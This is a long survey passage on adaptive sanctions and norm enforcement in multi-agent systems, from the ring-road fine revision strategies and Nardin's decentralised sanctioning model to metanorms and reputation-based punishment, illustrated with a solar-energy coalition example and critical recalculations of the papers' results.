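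When compliance was low, the assistants tightened the limits. This worked at least partly because of how the simulation defined a violation. A computer that exceeds every limit by 50% sends to six others when the limit is four and to three when it is two, so a stricter limit reduces its sending by the same proportion as a compliant computer's. If violators always sent to six others, only the compliant computers would cut back. Campos and colleagues recognise that the result may depend on their model of violation, and they did not simulate agents that reason about how to violate norms for their own benefit.

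The mechanism is therefore not an adaptive sanction scheme, and its success is little evidence of whether such schemes can govern agents with conflicting aims. In the experiments, each computer's goal was to get the data, and the system's goal was for every computer to have it. In the solar coalition, the method would change the 350 kWh that each household has to promise, which would not give Mary a reason to service her panels.

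The separate objection about knowledge still partly applies. The designer has to supply the goal and the formula that scores progress towards it. The assistants do not need to know in advance whether a change will help the system, because they try it and measure the result.

### When obeying a norm defeats its purpose

Tuning fines to a system's goal can mean lowering them. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives the example of a 10 km road with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of €10,000. The system's designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a driver who keeps to the limit needs 40. The designer could raise the limit to 20 km/h, apply it only in heavy traffic or end it halfway along the road. Lowering the fine to €5 would have a similar effect, because more drivers would then break the limit.

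Changing the limit would be more honest than keeping a rule that the designer hopes drivers will break. But the example shows why an institution may need to learn whether a norm helps before deciding how strictly to enforce it. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, presents a way to learn this for several norms at once, extending their 2019 work on revising one norm at a time.

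In one simulation, a city council has two goals for a two-lane ring road. Cars should complete a loop in a reasonable time, and few of them should be standing still. One norm limits speed and the other requires a minimum distance from the car ahead. The council can set a different fine for each norm in each context, which is defined by whether traffic is light or heavy and whether there is an obstacle.

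The institution records whether drivers obey each norm and whether the road meets the two goals. It uses these records to train a Bayesian network, which estimates, for each context, the probability of meeting the goals when drivers obey or violate each norm. If the overall probability is below the designer's threshold, the institution revises the fines in the context where the goals fail most often.

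### Six ways to revise the fines

Dell'Anna and colleagues propose six strategies for using the network's estimates. They can disagree, as an invented example shows. Suppose that drivers currently break the speed limit 50% of the time and the distance rule 80% of the time, and that the network has produced these estimates:

| Speed limit | Distance rule | Probability of meeting the goals |
|---|---|---|
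| Obeyed | Obeyed | 90% |
| Obeyed | Violated | 50% |
| Violated | Obeyed | 60% |
| Violated | Violated | 70% |

*Naive synergy* evaluates each norm separately, on the assumption that drivers will keep treating the other norm as they do now. Since most drivers break the distance rule, the probability of meeting the goals is 58% when drivers obey the speed limit and 68% when they break it, so the strategy suggests more speeding. It suggests fewer violations of the distance rule, because the probability is 75% when drivers obey that rule and 60% when they break it.

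The *combined synergy* strategy finds the best row in the table, where drivers obey both norms, and so suggests reducing violations of both.

*Naive sensitivity analysis* also calculates how large the change should be. The current probability of meeting the goals is 63%. To reach 70% by changing only the distance rule, the institution would have to reduce violations of it from 80% to about 33%. It could not reach 70% by changing only the speed limit, because the probability would be just 68% even if everyone broke it.

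*n-CPT sensitivity analysis* searches for a set of changes in the violation rates of all the norms together that would just bring the probability up to the threshold. The name refers to the network's conditional probability tables (CPTs).

*Synergy+MLE* starts from the best row and adds the most likely explanation of a failure, which is the combination of obeyed and violated norms that is most probable when the road's goals are not met. It firmly suggests reducing violations of a norm if obeying the norm helps and drivers usually break it when the goals are not met.

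The *state-based* strategy uses the same information but also considers how well drivers obey the norms overall, and revises only some norms at a time. For example, if drivers mostly obey and the goals still fail, it looks for a norm that works better when drivers break it.

### Turning a suggestion into a fine

These suggestions do not include a fine. The institution chooses the fine using estimates of what different types of driver want and how much they would pay to get it. The experiments had four types. The richest would pay up to 2 for breaking each norm, another would pay up to 1, and the other two would pay nothing. In an evenly mixed population, all drivers have a possible reason to break a norm when the fine is 0, half do at a fine of 1, a quarter at 2, and none at 3.

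These shares are upper limits on how often drivers will violate the norm, because traffic may prevent a driver from speeding. The institution searches for the closest untried set of fines whose upper limits fit the suggestion. If 40% of drivers are speeding and the strategy suggests a reduction, the institution chooses a fine of 2, since at most 25% would then speed. If 20% are speeding, it has to choose a fine of 3, even though a fine of 1 or 2 might be enough. Dell'Anna and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overshoot in this way and may then need further revisions.

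The upper limits are also wrong for norms that people can break unwillingly. If the council set a minimum speed of 70 km/h, heavy traffic could force careful drivers to break it, however high the fine. Dell'Anna and colleagues exclude such norms from their method. It would therefore not cover the promise of 350 kWh in the solar coalition, because a careful owner's panels can still fail.

### How quickly the search succeeds

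Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 12 experiments with three populations of drivers and four pairs of norms. Each norm in a pair could carry a fine of 0, 1, 2 or 3 in each of two contexts, light traffic with an obstacle and heavy traffic without one, which gave 256 possible sets of fines. Between 3 and 96 of these sets met the threshold, depending on the experiment. The researchers started each strategy once from every possible set and counted the revisions it made before reaching an acceptable one.

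The strategies differed most when few sets of fines were acceptable. The table gives the average number of revisions in the three hardest experiments. The last row shows the calculated performance of a random search that never repeats a set.

| Strategy | Evenly mixed drivers (6 acceptable sets) | Mostly cautious drivers (4 acceptable sets) | Mostly rich, fast drivers (3 acceptable sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
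| Naive synergy | 5.5 | 33.4 | 20.6 |
| Combined synergy | 9.1 | 28.0 | 38.4 |
| Naive sensitivity analysis | 16.5 | 36.6 | 52.3 |
| n-CPT sensitivity analysis | 12.4 | 8.0 | 12.2 |
| Synergy+MLE | 7.1 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| State-based | 5.8 | 10.4 | 32.8 |
| Random search | 35.7 | 50.4 | 63.3 |

n-CPT sensitivity analysis was the most reliable strategy, with an average of no more than about 12 revisions in any of the 12 experiments. It was not always quick, since one run with mostly rich, fast drivers took 162. Naive sensitivity analysis did worst in all three of these experiments. It calculates each change as if the other norm would stay the same, and then the institution changes both fines at once.

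The six strategies do better than random search, but by less than Dell'Anna and colleagues claim. In the hardest experiment, three of the 256 sets were acceptable, so a random search would find one after trying about a quarter of the sets on average. Dell'Anna and colleagues give this average as 98.8%, but that is the share of sets that are unacceptable, and a search would explore that many only in the worst case. In the easiest experiment, where 96 sets were acceptable, a random search would need about 1.6 revisions on average, and the six strategies needed between 1.1 and 1.4.

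Whether 12 revisions is a small number depends on how long each one takes. A simulated road can run under each new set of fines for as long as necessary. But the solar coalition gets one payment a month, so 12 revisions would take at least a year, and the neighbours might have bought new panels by then.

The network could also wrongly link obedience with failure, and the institution would then lower the fine for speeding. This can happen because drivers in a traffic jam have to go slowly, so they obey the speed limit when many cars are standing still. Separating light from heavy traffic reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because jams come and go in heavy traffic. The institution tests each revision on the road and keeps searching if it still misses its goals, so a mistaken inference is more likely to waste revisions than to leave a bad fine in place.

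### What the designer still has to supply

The designs leave different things to be learned:

| | Goal | Effect of behaviour or norms on the goal | Agents' preferences | Compliance with norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centeno and colleagues, 2010 | Given | Given, as a simulator | Learned | Not used |
| Centeno and Billhardt, 2011 | Given | Learned | Learned | Not used |
| Campos and colleagues | Given | Learned, after a start from a written rule | Not used | Not used |
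| Dell'Anna and colleagues, ring road | Given | Learned | Given | Observed perfectly |

Of the information the ring road system needs, the drivers' preferences are the hardest to obtain. Dell'Anna and colleagues assume that the institution has an accurate estimate of what each type of driver would pay, and that these preferences stay the same over time and in every context. They suggest that agents could declare their preferences when they join, or that the institution could learn them from behaviour. Declarations are unreliable when agents are self-interested, because drivers who know their answers will determine the fines have a reason to misstate what they would pay. Learning from behaviour is closer to what the incentivators do, and a system that combined the ring road and incentivator designs would need less information in advance than the ring road system does.

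The goal column supports Nardin and colleagues, since none of these institutions can determine the system's goal on its own. Nardin and colleagues also claim that such schemes need advance information about whether the system is gaining or losing. This fits less well, because the assistants and the ring road's institution both measure it during operation.

The goal can also be a set of conditions that the system either meets or fails, rather than a global utility function. On the ring road, the average loop should take less than 2.5 times as long as on an empty road, and fewer than 5% of cars should be standing still in light traffic, or fewer than 25% in heavy traffic. The council does not have to decide how many halted cars a faster loop is worth, as it would with a weighted sum. As with a violation target, people who weigh loop time and halted cars differently could still accept both conditions.

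The drawback of this simplicity is that a road with slightly too many halted cars counts as the same failure as a road where nothing moves, so the institution cannot prefer a small failure to a large one. Someone also has to choose the cut-off points. Dell'Anna and colleagues chose theirs after preliminary runs to obtain a varied set of experiments, but a real council would have to justify its choice to the drivers who pay the fines.

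## Leaving the choice of sanction to the participants

The ring road's council had to choose goals and cut-off points before it could set a fine. Nardin and colleagues propose that participants decide for themselves whether and how to react to a violation, using what they know about the violator and the circumstances. Nobody then has to score the state of the whole system. For example, John and Joseph can decide how to respond to Mary without agreeing on whether the electricity market did well that month.

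This arrangement makes most sense where the useful information is local. John has dealt with Mary before and can ask her what went wrong, while an institution reading her meter can see only the shortfall. A neighbour may also know that Mary values her good name more than $20, which an incentivator would have to discover by trial and error. Neighbours can also advise Mary to have her panels serviced, which takes almost no effort and addresses the cause of the breakdown, whereas a lawsuit may be slow and achieve little.

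Nardin and colleagues set three requirements for a sanctioning process of this kind:

- It supports several categories of sanction, such as legal action, exclusion and criticism.
- It can link several possible sanctions to the same violation, or to the same act of compliance.
- It lets whoever reacts reason about which sanction fits, given factors such as the violator's history and the cause of the violation.

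According to Nardin and colleagues, no earlier mechanism for multi-agent systems meets all three requirements. Most use a single category of sanction that the designer chose in advance, and some apply sanctions automatically. Even schemes in which peers adjust the strength of a punishment offer only material penalties. None deals well with a decision to waive a sanction.

People seem to weigh several factors before they punish. Nardin and colleagues cite experiments by Petersen, Sell and colleagues in which the seriousness of an offence determined how severely people punished, but the offender's value to them also affected whether they punished at all. These findings support the third requirement as a description of human behaviour, but they do not show that sanctions chosen this way produce more compliance than a fixed fine.

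### Six ways to classify a sanction

To help participants compare their options, Nardin and colleagues classify sanctions along six dimensions:

- Purpose: a sanction can punish, reward, guide the target towards compliance, enable it to comply, or incapacitate it for a limited time.
- Issuer: a formal sanction comes from a recognised authority or a binding agreement, and an informal one from other members of the society.
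- Locus: a sanction is self-directed if the party that applies it also receives it, and otherwise other-directed.
- Mode: a direct sanction affects the target immediately, while an indirect one works through what other parties do later.
- Polarity: a sanction is positive or negative.
- Discernability: the target either notices the sanction or probably does not.

They classify the possible reactions to Mary's breakdown as follows:

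| Reaction | Purpose | Issuer | Locus | Mode | Polarity | Does Mary notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary blames herself | Punishment | Informal | Self | Direct | Negative | Yes |
| John and Joseph suggest regular servicing | Guidance | Informal | Other | Direct | Positive | Yes |
| John and Joseph trust her less | Punishment | Informal | Self | Indirect | Negative | No |
| John and Joseph request compensation | Punishment | Formal | Other | Direct | Negative | Yes |
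| John and Joseph tell others she is unreliable | Punishment | Informal | Other | Indirect | Negative | No |

Lower trust counts as self-directed because John and Joseph change only their own opinions, although the opinions are about Mary.

The dimensions show trade-offs that a scheme limited to fines would leave out. A neighbour who fears retaliation can choose a sanction that Mary will not notice. But Mary would then have trouble connecting it with her lapse, so the sanction would protect the neighbour from another loss without giving Mary a reason to service her panels.

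The categories are not always clear, however. Nardin and colleagues treat Mary's self-blame as noticeable but label guilt unnoticeable when they classify an older list of sanctions. Agents that compare how well different categories work would need more consistent labels.

### From a broken panel to a decision

The sanctioning process has five capabilities, which one central body could hold or many agents could share. It also has two stores of information, *De Jure* and *De Facto*. *De Jure* contains the norms, the possible sanctions and the links between them. In the coalition, it would link the promise of 350 kWh to the reactions in the table. *De Facto* contains what has happened, including past violations, the sanctions that followed and how well they worked.

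Mary's breakdown would pass through the process like this:

1. A *Detector* compares Mary's delivery with the norm and finds a violation. John and Joseph can both do this. In larger systems, Nardin and colleagues expect Detectors to miss some violations, because some communications are confidential and it may be impossible to identify who acted.
2. An *Evaluator* decides whether to react and how. John has had good experiences with Mary, so he treats the failure as an exception and waives the sanction. Joseph has no experience with her. He looks at how others usually react to such failures and decides to tell people that she is unreliable.
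3. An *Executor* carries out the decision. Joseph can spread the word himself, but a formal sanction may need someone else, as a judge needs the police to imprison an offender.
4. A *Controller* records the sanction and watches what follows. Joseph checks whether his warning has stopped Mary from finding new partners. If it has, he gives that sanction a higher value for this kind of fault, and otherwise a lower one.
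5. A *Legislator* revises the norms and sanctions when they no longer match what people do. If the neighbours always forgave accidental breakdowns, for example, it could write that exception into the norm.

Since the aim is compliance, Joseph should check whether Mary keeps her next promise. Instead, he checks whether she finds partners. He would count his warning as a success if she had her panels serviced the next day but still found no partners, and as a failure if she found partners and supplied them reliably.

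John's waiver also depends on information that is hard to get. The breakdown was an accident in that Mary did not intend it, but she had ignored the advice on servicing. John forgives her because of her track record, without needing to investigate. Newcomers have none, and in an open system many agents will know as little about each other as Joseph knows about Mary. If they all copy the usual reaction, a harsh habit can persist simply because it is already in the record of past reactions.

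### When one neighbour forgives

Forgiveness can change whether servicing is worthwhile for Mary. In the earlier case, her panels fail without a $30 servicing, and a breakdown costs her $17.50 in income. It also costs John and Joseph $10.50 each, because they get the lower price. If Mary expects both of them to claim compensation, skipping the servicing will cost her $38.50, so she pays for it. If she expects John to forgive her, skipping it will cost only $28, so she saves $2 by letting the panels fail.

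John's decision may be reasonable on its own, and so may Joseph's. Together they leave Mary with too little reason to keep her promise.

Separate reactions can also add up to too harsh a sanction. If the neighbours formed coalitions every month and Joseph's warning kept Mary out of all of them, she would lose $10.50 a month, or $126 in a year. Joseph might think that excessive for one breakdown, but he can't easily take back a rumour once other people have acted on it.

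Nardin and colleagues address this with the two stores of information. An Evaluator can look up which sanctions other agents have already applied, and a Legislator can change the rules if the results are poor. This could prevent some excessive or inadequate reactions if the agents share their records. But the model also allows agents to keep part of *De Facto* private, and it has no rule for how one agent should adjust to another's choice. Nardin and colleagues leave techniques for choosing sanctions to future work, along with a formal version of the model and experiments with people.

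Each participant also needs a good deal of information to judge what happened, why, how a sanction will affect the violator and what it will cost to apply, though none needs a global utility function. In the example, when the energy provider fails, the broker may have to survey a sample of its customers to estimate the damage before deciding whether to complain. The regulatory agency then has to establish whether the complaint is legitimate. Because the decision is decentralised, several parties may have to do similar work.

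Nardin and colleagues demonstrate the model on the same energy-trading scenario from which they drew the requirements. This shows that the model can represent a wide range of reactions, but experiments are needed to determine whether those reactions would increase compliance.

### Gossip and punishment in Gavel

In 2018, de Lima and colleagues implemented the model in a software framework called Gavel, which provides the two stores, the five capabilities and a register of which agents may use each capability. Each sanction has labels from the typology and conditions under which an agent may apply it. An Evaluator can choose among the sanctions linked to a norm or choose none, and an Executor can still refuse to act. De Lima and colleagues add a fourth requirement, that the content of a sanction should adapt to the context, for example by being harsher for larger violations.

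They tested Gavel with a public goods game, in which everyone benefits from contributions to a common pool but each player is tempted to let others contribute. The game had 400 agents, each with 50 tokens. In every round, the agents formed random groups of five, and each put one token into the pool or kept it. The game then tripled the pool and divided it equally within the group. A contributed token returned only 0.6 tokens to its owner, so keeping it was always worth 0.4 more.

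There were 100 agents of each type:

- Cooperators always contributed and never sanctioned anyone.
- Free-riders never contributed and never sanctioned anyone.
- Nice agents always contributed, and could sanction free-riders if they detected more than 20% of them in their group.
- Mean agents could sanction in the same circumstances, but then kept their own token. Otherwise they contributed.

A punishment took either 2 or 5 tokens from its target and cost the punisher 0.2 or 1. Gossip was free, but each agent could send only ten messages a round. A message told an agent in another group about the target's reputation, which the receiver combined with its own experience:

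reputation = W × (share of good experiences with the target) + (1 − W) × (average reputation reported by others),

where W is the weight on the agent's own experience. An agent with a reputation below 0.6 counted as a free-rider.

The experiment compared two ways of choosing a sanction. Agents using the *Random* strategy chose between gossip and punishment by chance. Agents using the *Threshold* strategy drew a random number between 0 and 1, punished the target if its reputation was lower than that number, and gossiped otherwise. They therefore punished a target with a reputation of 0.4 in 60% of cases and a target with a reputation of 0 in every case.

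De Lima and colleagues ran each combination of strategy and costs ten times, for 100 rounds. With the Random strategy, no more than 70% of agents contributed when a punishment took 2 tokens. When it took 5, all agents still in the game contributed from about round 70. With the Threshold strategy, contributions reached 100% for all four combinations of costs, and when punishments were large, they reached it sooner than with Random.

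De Lima and colleagues attribute the improvement to agents reasoning about which sanction to apply. But the Threshold strategy also punishes persistent free-riders about twice as often as the Random strategy does, because free-riders' reputations are close to 0. Suppose a free-rider is always in a group with two contributors, and one member reacts to it each round. The free-rider receives 1.2 tokens a round from the pool. If a punishment takes 2 tokens, the Random strategy takes an average of 1 token a round, so the free-rider keeps gaining tokens. The Threshold strategy takes nearly 2, so the free-rider runs out after about 63 rounds. Agents that always punished might have done just as well, but the experiment did not include any.

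The free-riders also never changed their behaviour. The game removed agents whose tokens fell below zero, and de Lima and colleagues attribute full cooperation under the Random strategy to these removals. The result therefore shows that peers can drive out agents who never cooperate, not that they can persuade them to comply. The equivalent in the solar coalition would be bankrupting Mary rather than getting her panels serviced.

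Gossip also had a limited role. The game formed groups at random, so agents could not avoid partners with bad reputations. Gossip could only help other agents decide whom to sanction and how. Joseph's warning about Mary differs because the neighbours can refuse to join a coalition with her.

The game also does not explain why agents would keep spending tokens on punishment. A cooperator receives the same share of the pool as a nice agent in its group but spends nothing on enforcement. If nice agents could change their strategy, they would save tokens by leaving the punishing to others, but the experiment fixes each agent's type. It assumes that agents never lie and includes no Legislator. De Lima and colleagues acknowledge that the flexibility of their framework makes the results harder to control and predict.

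### Writing the exception into the rule

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) gives agents a language, NPL(s), for stating when a sanction applies. NPL(s) extends NPL, an existing language for writing norms that could express a sanction only as a further obligation. In the new language, a sanction has its own rule, which a norm can trigger when an agent fulfils an obligation, misses its deadline or no longer has to meet it.

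In one example, Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she misses the deadline and is not in an emergency, a sanction rule creates a fine, and another norm gives Bob two seconds to apply it. If he does not, a further rule calls for his removal from the system.

This example suggests that making enforcement an obligation can keep agents from leaving it to others. But Bob then loses the freedom John used when he forgave Mary, and something has to make sure that the sanction against Bob himself takes effect. Yan and colleagues assume that the system's environment can remove him, which would make the final sanction depend on central machinery again.

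The emergency condition can also be used to write a waiver in advance. For example, a coalition rule could require compensation for any shortfall unless an accident caused it. This rule is short, but the agent applying it still needs a reliable belief about the cause.

Yan and colleagues build NPL(s) into a belief-desire-intention architecture, a common design for software agents that represents what an agent believes, what it wants and what it has committed to doing. The language's interpreter acts as the Detector and adds any violations and sanctions to the agent's beliefs. These beliefs trigger plans for choosing or carrying out a reaction. Agents can have different plans, so they can respond differently to the same violation, as John and Joseph did.

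The case study is a laboratory plant called myJoghurt, which fills bottles with liquids such as milk and yoghurt. A valve agent estimates how quickly each liquid flows and decides how far to open the valve. A unit agent runs the filling station, and a plant agent assigns orders to stations. If a bottle contains too much or too little, the reaction depends on the record:

| Condition | Reaction |
|---|---|
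| The valve agent's past performance falls below a threshold | The unit agent tells it to adjust its flow estimate |
| Three violations in a row | The unit agent starts the valve's self-cleaning procedure |
| The unit agent's past performance falls below a threshold | The plant agent lowers its assessment of the unit agent |
| Five violations in a row | The plant agent stops sending it orders, or calls for a manual repair |

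A fine would do little about a clogged valve, so the plant is a good example of why a system may need several kinds of sanction. It is a weaker example of governing uncontrolled agents, because the valve agent has no reason to fill bottles badly. Yan and colleagues also assume that Executors obey, and they leave out the Controller and the Legislator. They have not yet tested the system on the real plant, so the case study does not show whether the sanctions make filling more accurate.

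The typology is hard to apply consistently here as well. Yan and colleagues classify all five sanctions as negative, including the instruction to adjust the flow estimate, which they describe as guidance, although the similar advice to Mary about servicing counted as positive in 2016.

### Returning some control to an organisation

More recent work from the same research group gives organisations a larger role. In *A Unified View on Regulation Management in Multi-Agent Systems*, Yan, Nardin and colleagues accept that leaving regulation entirely to agents can make a system inconsistent or unpredictable, because each agent sees only part of it. They suggest hybrids in which an organisation looks after the system's overall objectives while agents adapt enforcement to local circumstances. They classify 11 existing frameworks and find eight run by organisations, two by agents and one hybrid. They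 have not yet compared the benefits of these designs.

*A Normative Model to Adapt the Regulation Management of Multi-Agent Systems* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) lets a system change who enforces its norms while it runs. Its example is a skateboard assembly line. If a central regulator becomes overloaded, a norm obliges a governing agent to share enforcement with the agents at the workstations. If time is short, another norm removes the evaluation step from the sequence of detecting, evaluating and executing.

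That shortcut removes the step in which John forgave Mary. Without an Evaluator, a violation would presumably lead straight to a preset sanction, as in the earlier mechanisms that Nardin and colleagues criticised. Losing that step may be acceptable on an assembly line for a few minutes, but it would be more serious for a household with a medical emergency. Yan and colleagues have built a prototype but do not report how either change affects compliance.

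Work on language-model agents also divides the decision between participants and a higher authority. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), each agent may report another for violating the system's norms and give a reason, and the reports may lead to a ban. The agents' prompt describes upholding the norms as everyone's responsibility, but reporting is optional. A language model with a separate prompt is instructed to judge whether a violation occurred, using only the norms and the agent's recent actions and assuming nothing about the wider context. Under those instructions, it could establish that Mary broke her promise, but not whether her neighbours should forgive her.

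Participants may also develop shared expectations about how to respond to violations. *Emergence of Secondary Norm from Distributed Interaction of Autonomous Agents* (Zappia, Muzaffarov and colleagues, 2026) simulates how such norms can arise from agents' interactions. According to the paper, getting a whole decentralised system to accept them remains a challenge.

Ajmeri, Nardin and Singh, who co-wrote the 2016 article, now argue that a socio-technical system needs guidance. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting when a system's norms and its members' values do not match, then refining the norms and influencing the values. This does not require a global utility function, but someone must judge when the mismatch is serious enough to act on and whether to change the norms or the members' values.

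## Agents that set punishment from their own observations

An agent that decides for itself how to react to a violation needs a way to choose how hard to punish. Two models give agents formulas for this. In the 2011 model, the punishment depends on how many agents broke the norm in the last two rounds. In the 2012 model, it depends on the violator's past behaviour. Neither model uses a global utility function or an institution that sets penalties. However, agents with their own aims need a reason to punish, unlike an institution that a designer can program to do so.

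### Why agents leave punishment to others

Suppose that five households each have to clean part of a shared set of solar panels every month. Skipping the work saves a household $1 and costs each of the others $0.50 in lost power. Any household can punish another, which costs the punisher $1 and the target $3. One household never does its share, and a single punishment would make it comply from then on. The table shows how much better or worse off each household would be than if nobody punished:

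| | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 4 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The punisher | −$0.50 | $0 | +$1 | +$4 |
| Each of the three bystanders | +$0.50 | +$1 | +$2 | +$5 |
| The offender | −$4 | −$5 | −$7 | −$13 |
| All five together | −$3 | −$2 | $0 | +$6 |

A bystander ends up $1 better off than the punisher, no matter how long the effect lasts. Punishment is therefore a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they pay for it. Each household would rather another household did the punishing.

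The group also needs four months to recover the $4 that one punishment destroys. If all four households punished the same offence, they would destroy $16, which would take 16 months to recover.

### Punishing agents who do not punish

One solution is to pay agents for monitoring. Another, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986, is to have agents punish anyone who lets a violation pass. This is a metanorm, a norm about enforcing a norm. In the example, a household that ignores the offender saves $1 but risks losing $3. If the chance of being punished for doing nothing is above one in three, the household should punish the offender, even if it gains nothing from the offender's reform.

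Punishing bystanders also lowers an agent's payoff, so agents again have a reason not to do it. Axelrod's model avoids this problem by giving each agent a single trait, vengefulness, which determines how likely it is to punish violators and also those who spare them. An agent therefore cannot avoid this loss by punishing only violators. If it could, the metanorm would need a further norm to support it.

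*Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability* (Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues, 2012) describes other limits of Axelrod's model. In the model, any agent may observe any violation, and every violator receives the same punishment. Successful strategies spread by an evolutionary process, which requires a central authority that knows every agent's score. Random changes in this process also cause the norm to collapse in the long run.

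A metanorm also leaves little room for forgiveness. When John forgave Mary for her broken panels, a strict metanorm would have required Joseph to punish him. Inaction is harder to detect than a violation, because Joseph would have to know that John had noticed Mary's shortfall and chosen not to punish her.

### Adding a message to the cost

In *Dynamic Sanctioning for Robust and Cost-Efficient Norm Compliance*, Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2011) model agents that are worse off after punishing but ignore this when they decide whether to punish. The model thus assumes away the public good problem, and the paper examines which kind of punishment works best.

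Villatoro and colleagues compare two ways of penalizing an agent that breaks a norm. What they call "punishment" only imposes the penalty. What they call "sanction" also tells the agent that it broke a norm and should comply in future. For example, Joseph could deduct $10 from Mary's income without comment, or he could deduct it and explain that members are expected to service their panels. Both are sanctions in the broader sense, so "bare punishment" and "punishment with a message" are clearer names.

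The agents meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator receives nothing. A cooperator can then punish a partner who defected.

Whether an agent cooperates depends on self-interest, which favours whichever action has recently brought better results, and on the norm's salience, or how important the norm seems to the agent. Salience begins to matter once the agent has received at least two messages about the norm and observed ten actions that follow or defend it. After that, a punishment with a message raises salience three times as much as a punishment without one, and seeing a defector go unpunished lowers it. Only agents that have recognised the norm can add the message.

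Villatoro and colleagues tested punishments of 3 and 5. Defecting against a cooperator yields 2 more than cooperating, so a punishment of 3 removes the advantage only if the cooperator punishes more than two times in three. For a punishment of 5, the threshold is two times in five. With a punishment of 3, cooperation took hold when punishments came with a message and at least ten agents held the norm from the start. The same punishment without a message did not establish cooperation.

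### Adjusting to the number of defectors

A second set of experiments let agents adapt the amount. After each round, they compare the number of defectors with the number in the round before:

- If the number has not fallen and is above a tolerated level, the punishment rises by 0.1.
- If the number has fallen or is below the tolerated level, the punishment falls by 0.1.

Suppose agents tolerate 10 defectors, and the number of defectors rises from 20 to 25, then falls to 15 and then 12. A punishment of 3.0 would rise to 3.1, then fall to 3.0 and 2.9, although there are still more than 10 defectors. The institution of Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira would have kept raising its fine until violations fell to the tolerated number.

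The results below are averages over populations with different numbers of initial norm holders. The total cost is the number of punishments multiplied by their average size. The rows for punishment with a message include some punishments without one, given by agents that had not yet recognised the norm.

| | Punishments per round | Average size | Total cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare, fixed | 4.87 | 5.00 | 24.4 |
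| Bare, adaptive | 2.11 | 5.16 | 10.9 |
| With a message, fixed | 1.59 | 5.00 | 7.9 |
| With a message, adaptive | 1.16 | 3.70 | 4.3 |

Adding a message to fixed punishments lowered their cost by 67%. Adapting the amount lowered the cost by less, 55% for punishment without a message and 46% for punishment with one. Villatoro and colleagues' text gives these reductions as 32%, 66% and 56%, which does not match their own figures. The 32% appears to be the share of the cost that remained.

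Adaptation did not make punishments without a message milder on average. When defectors became rare, agents lowered the punishment until defecting became worthwhile again, and then had to raise it. When a message accompanied the punishment, salience kept many agents cooperating after the punishment had fallen.

Salience also helped when new free-riders joined. Under the adaptive rule, populations that used messages kept cooperation high with up to 200 newcomers, but in populations that used punishment alone, cooperation collapsed with 100.

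These benefits depend on agents caring about the norm for its own sake. Villatoro and colleagues based the strength of this motive on joint research with experimental economists, so it may be realistic for people. But a trading program built only to maximise profit would ignore the message that comes with a punishment and respond only to the punishment.

The adaptive rule needs only the number of defectors in two successive rounds and a tolerated level, which serves as a violation target. In the fully connected version of the model, however, every agent can observe the whole population, so each has the same count as a central institution would. Villatoro and colleagues also ran the model on a network where agents observe only their neighbours. Cooperation reached the same final level but took longer to spread.

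### Punishing according to the violator's record

Mahmoud and colleagues base the punishment on how often the particular agent has broken the norm, rather than on a count of defectors. Their agents share files in a network, and the norm is to provide a file when another agent requests it. The punishment is

unit × d × d/(d + c),

where d is the number of times the punisher remembers the agent breaking the norm and c is the number of times it remembers the agent complying. The punisher remembers only the last 20 interactions, so that old offences eventually stop counting.

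With a unit of 1, an agent that broke the norm once in 10 interactions receives a punishment of 0.1, and one that broke it 10 times in 20 receives 5. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the punishment should also reflect how serious each violation is, but their formula has no term for this, so refusing to share one song would count as much as refusing to share a whole library.

They tested the formula on 1,000 agents in a network where a few agents had many connections and most had few. An agent could request a file from any other agent, with other agents relaying the request. Only the requester could punish a refusal. The relaying agents could observe the exchange and punish the requester if it did not punish a refusal.

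The agents learned from experience how often to break the norm and how often to punish. In all 1,000 runs, they ended up doing both frequently. The frequent punishment caused losses for the population and produced little compliance.

The punishments were too weak to deter anyone because refusing a request gained an agent 3, while under the formula, a punisher that had met the agent only once could impose at most 1. To impose more than 3, the punisher would have to remember at least four violations, but two strangers in a network of 1,000 rarely meet again. Agents still kept punishing because of the metanorm.

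To solve this, Mahmoud and colleagues let the punisher ask the relays for their assessments of the violator. It averages these, then averages the result with its own assessment. Suppose the punisher has seen one violation in one interaction, while one relay has seen six violations in six interactions and another has seen eight in eight. The punisher's own assessment is 1 and the relays' average is 7, so the punishment is 4, which is enough to make the refusal unprofitable. With this change, agents continued to punish but broke the norm much less often.

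The remedy assumes that relays report truthfully. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that agents have a reason to be honest because the whole population benefits from the norm. But this raises the public good problem again, because a relay that competes with the accused agent might gain more from a false report than it would lose from a slightly weaker norm.

### Refusing to deal with violators

Agents can also use reputation to ostracise a violator, which means they stop dealing with it. Mahmoud and colleagues describe a system by de Pinninck and colleagues (2010) in which agents permanently cut off those that break norms. The system worked well for file sharing, but it gives violators no chance to change their behaviour.

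Temporary exclusion gives them that chance, but someone has to choose its length. A long exclusion wastes the contribution of an agent that a short one would have deterred, and a short one may not deter an agent that gains a lot from violations. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore recommend adapting the length to each agent.

Ostracism can cost the punishers money, even though they only have to refuse to deal with someone. In the solar coalition, excluding Mary would cost John and Joseph $10.50 each for every month in which she would have delivered, unless someone like George took her place.

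### Whether people gain from punishing each other

Researchers have used public goods games like the one in Gavel to test peer punishment in people. In a common version, each member of a group of four receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. Every contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to each member, so the contributor loses 0.6 tokens but the group as a whole gains 0.6.

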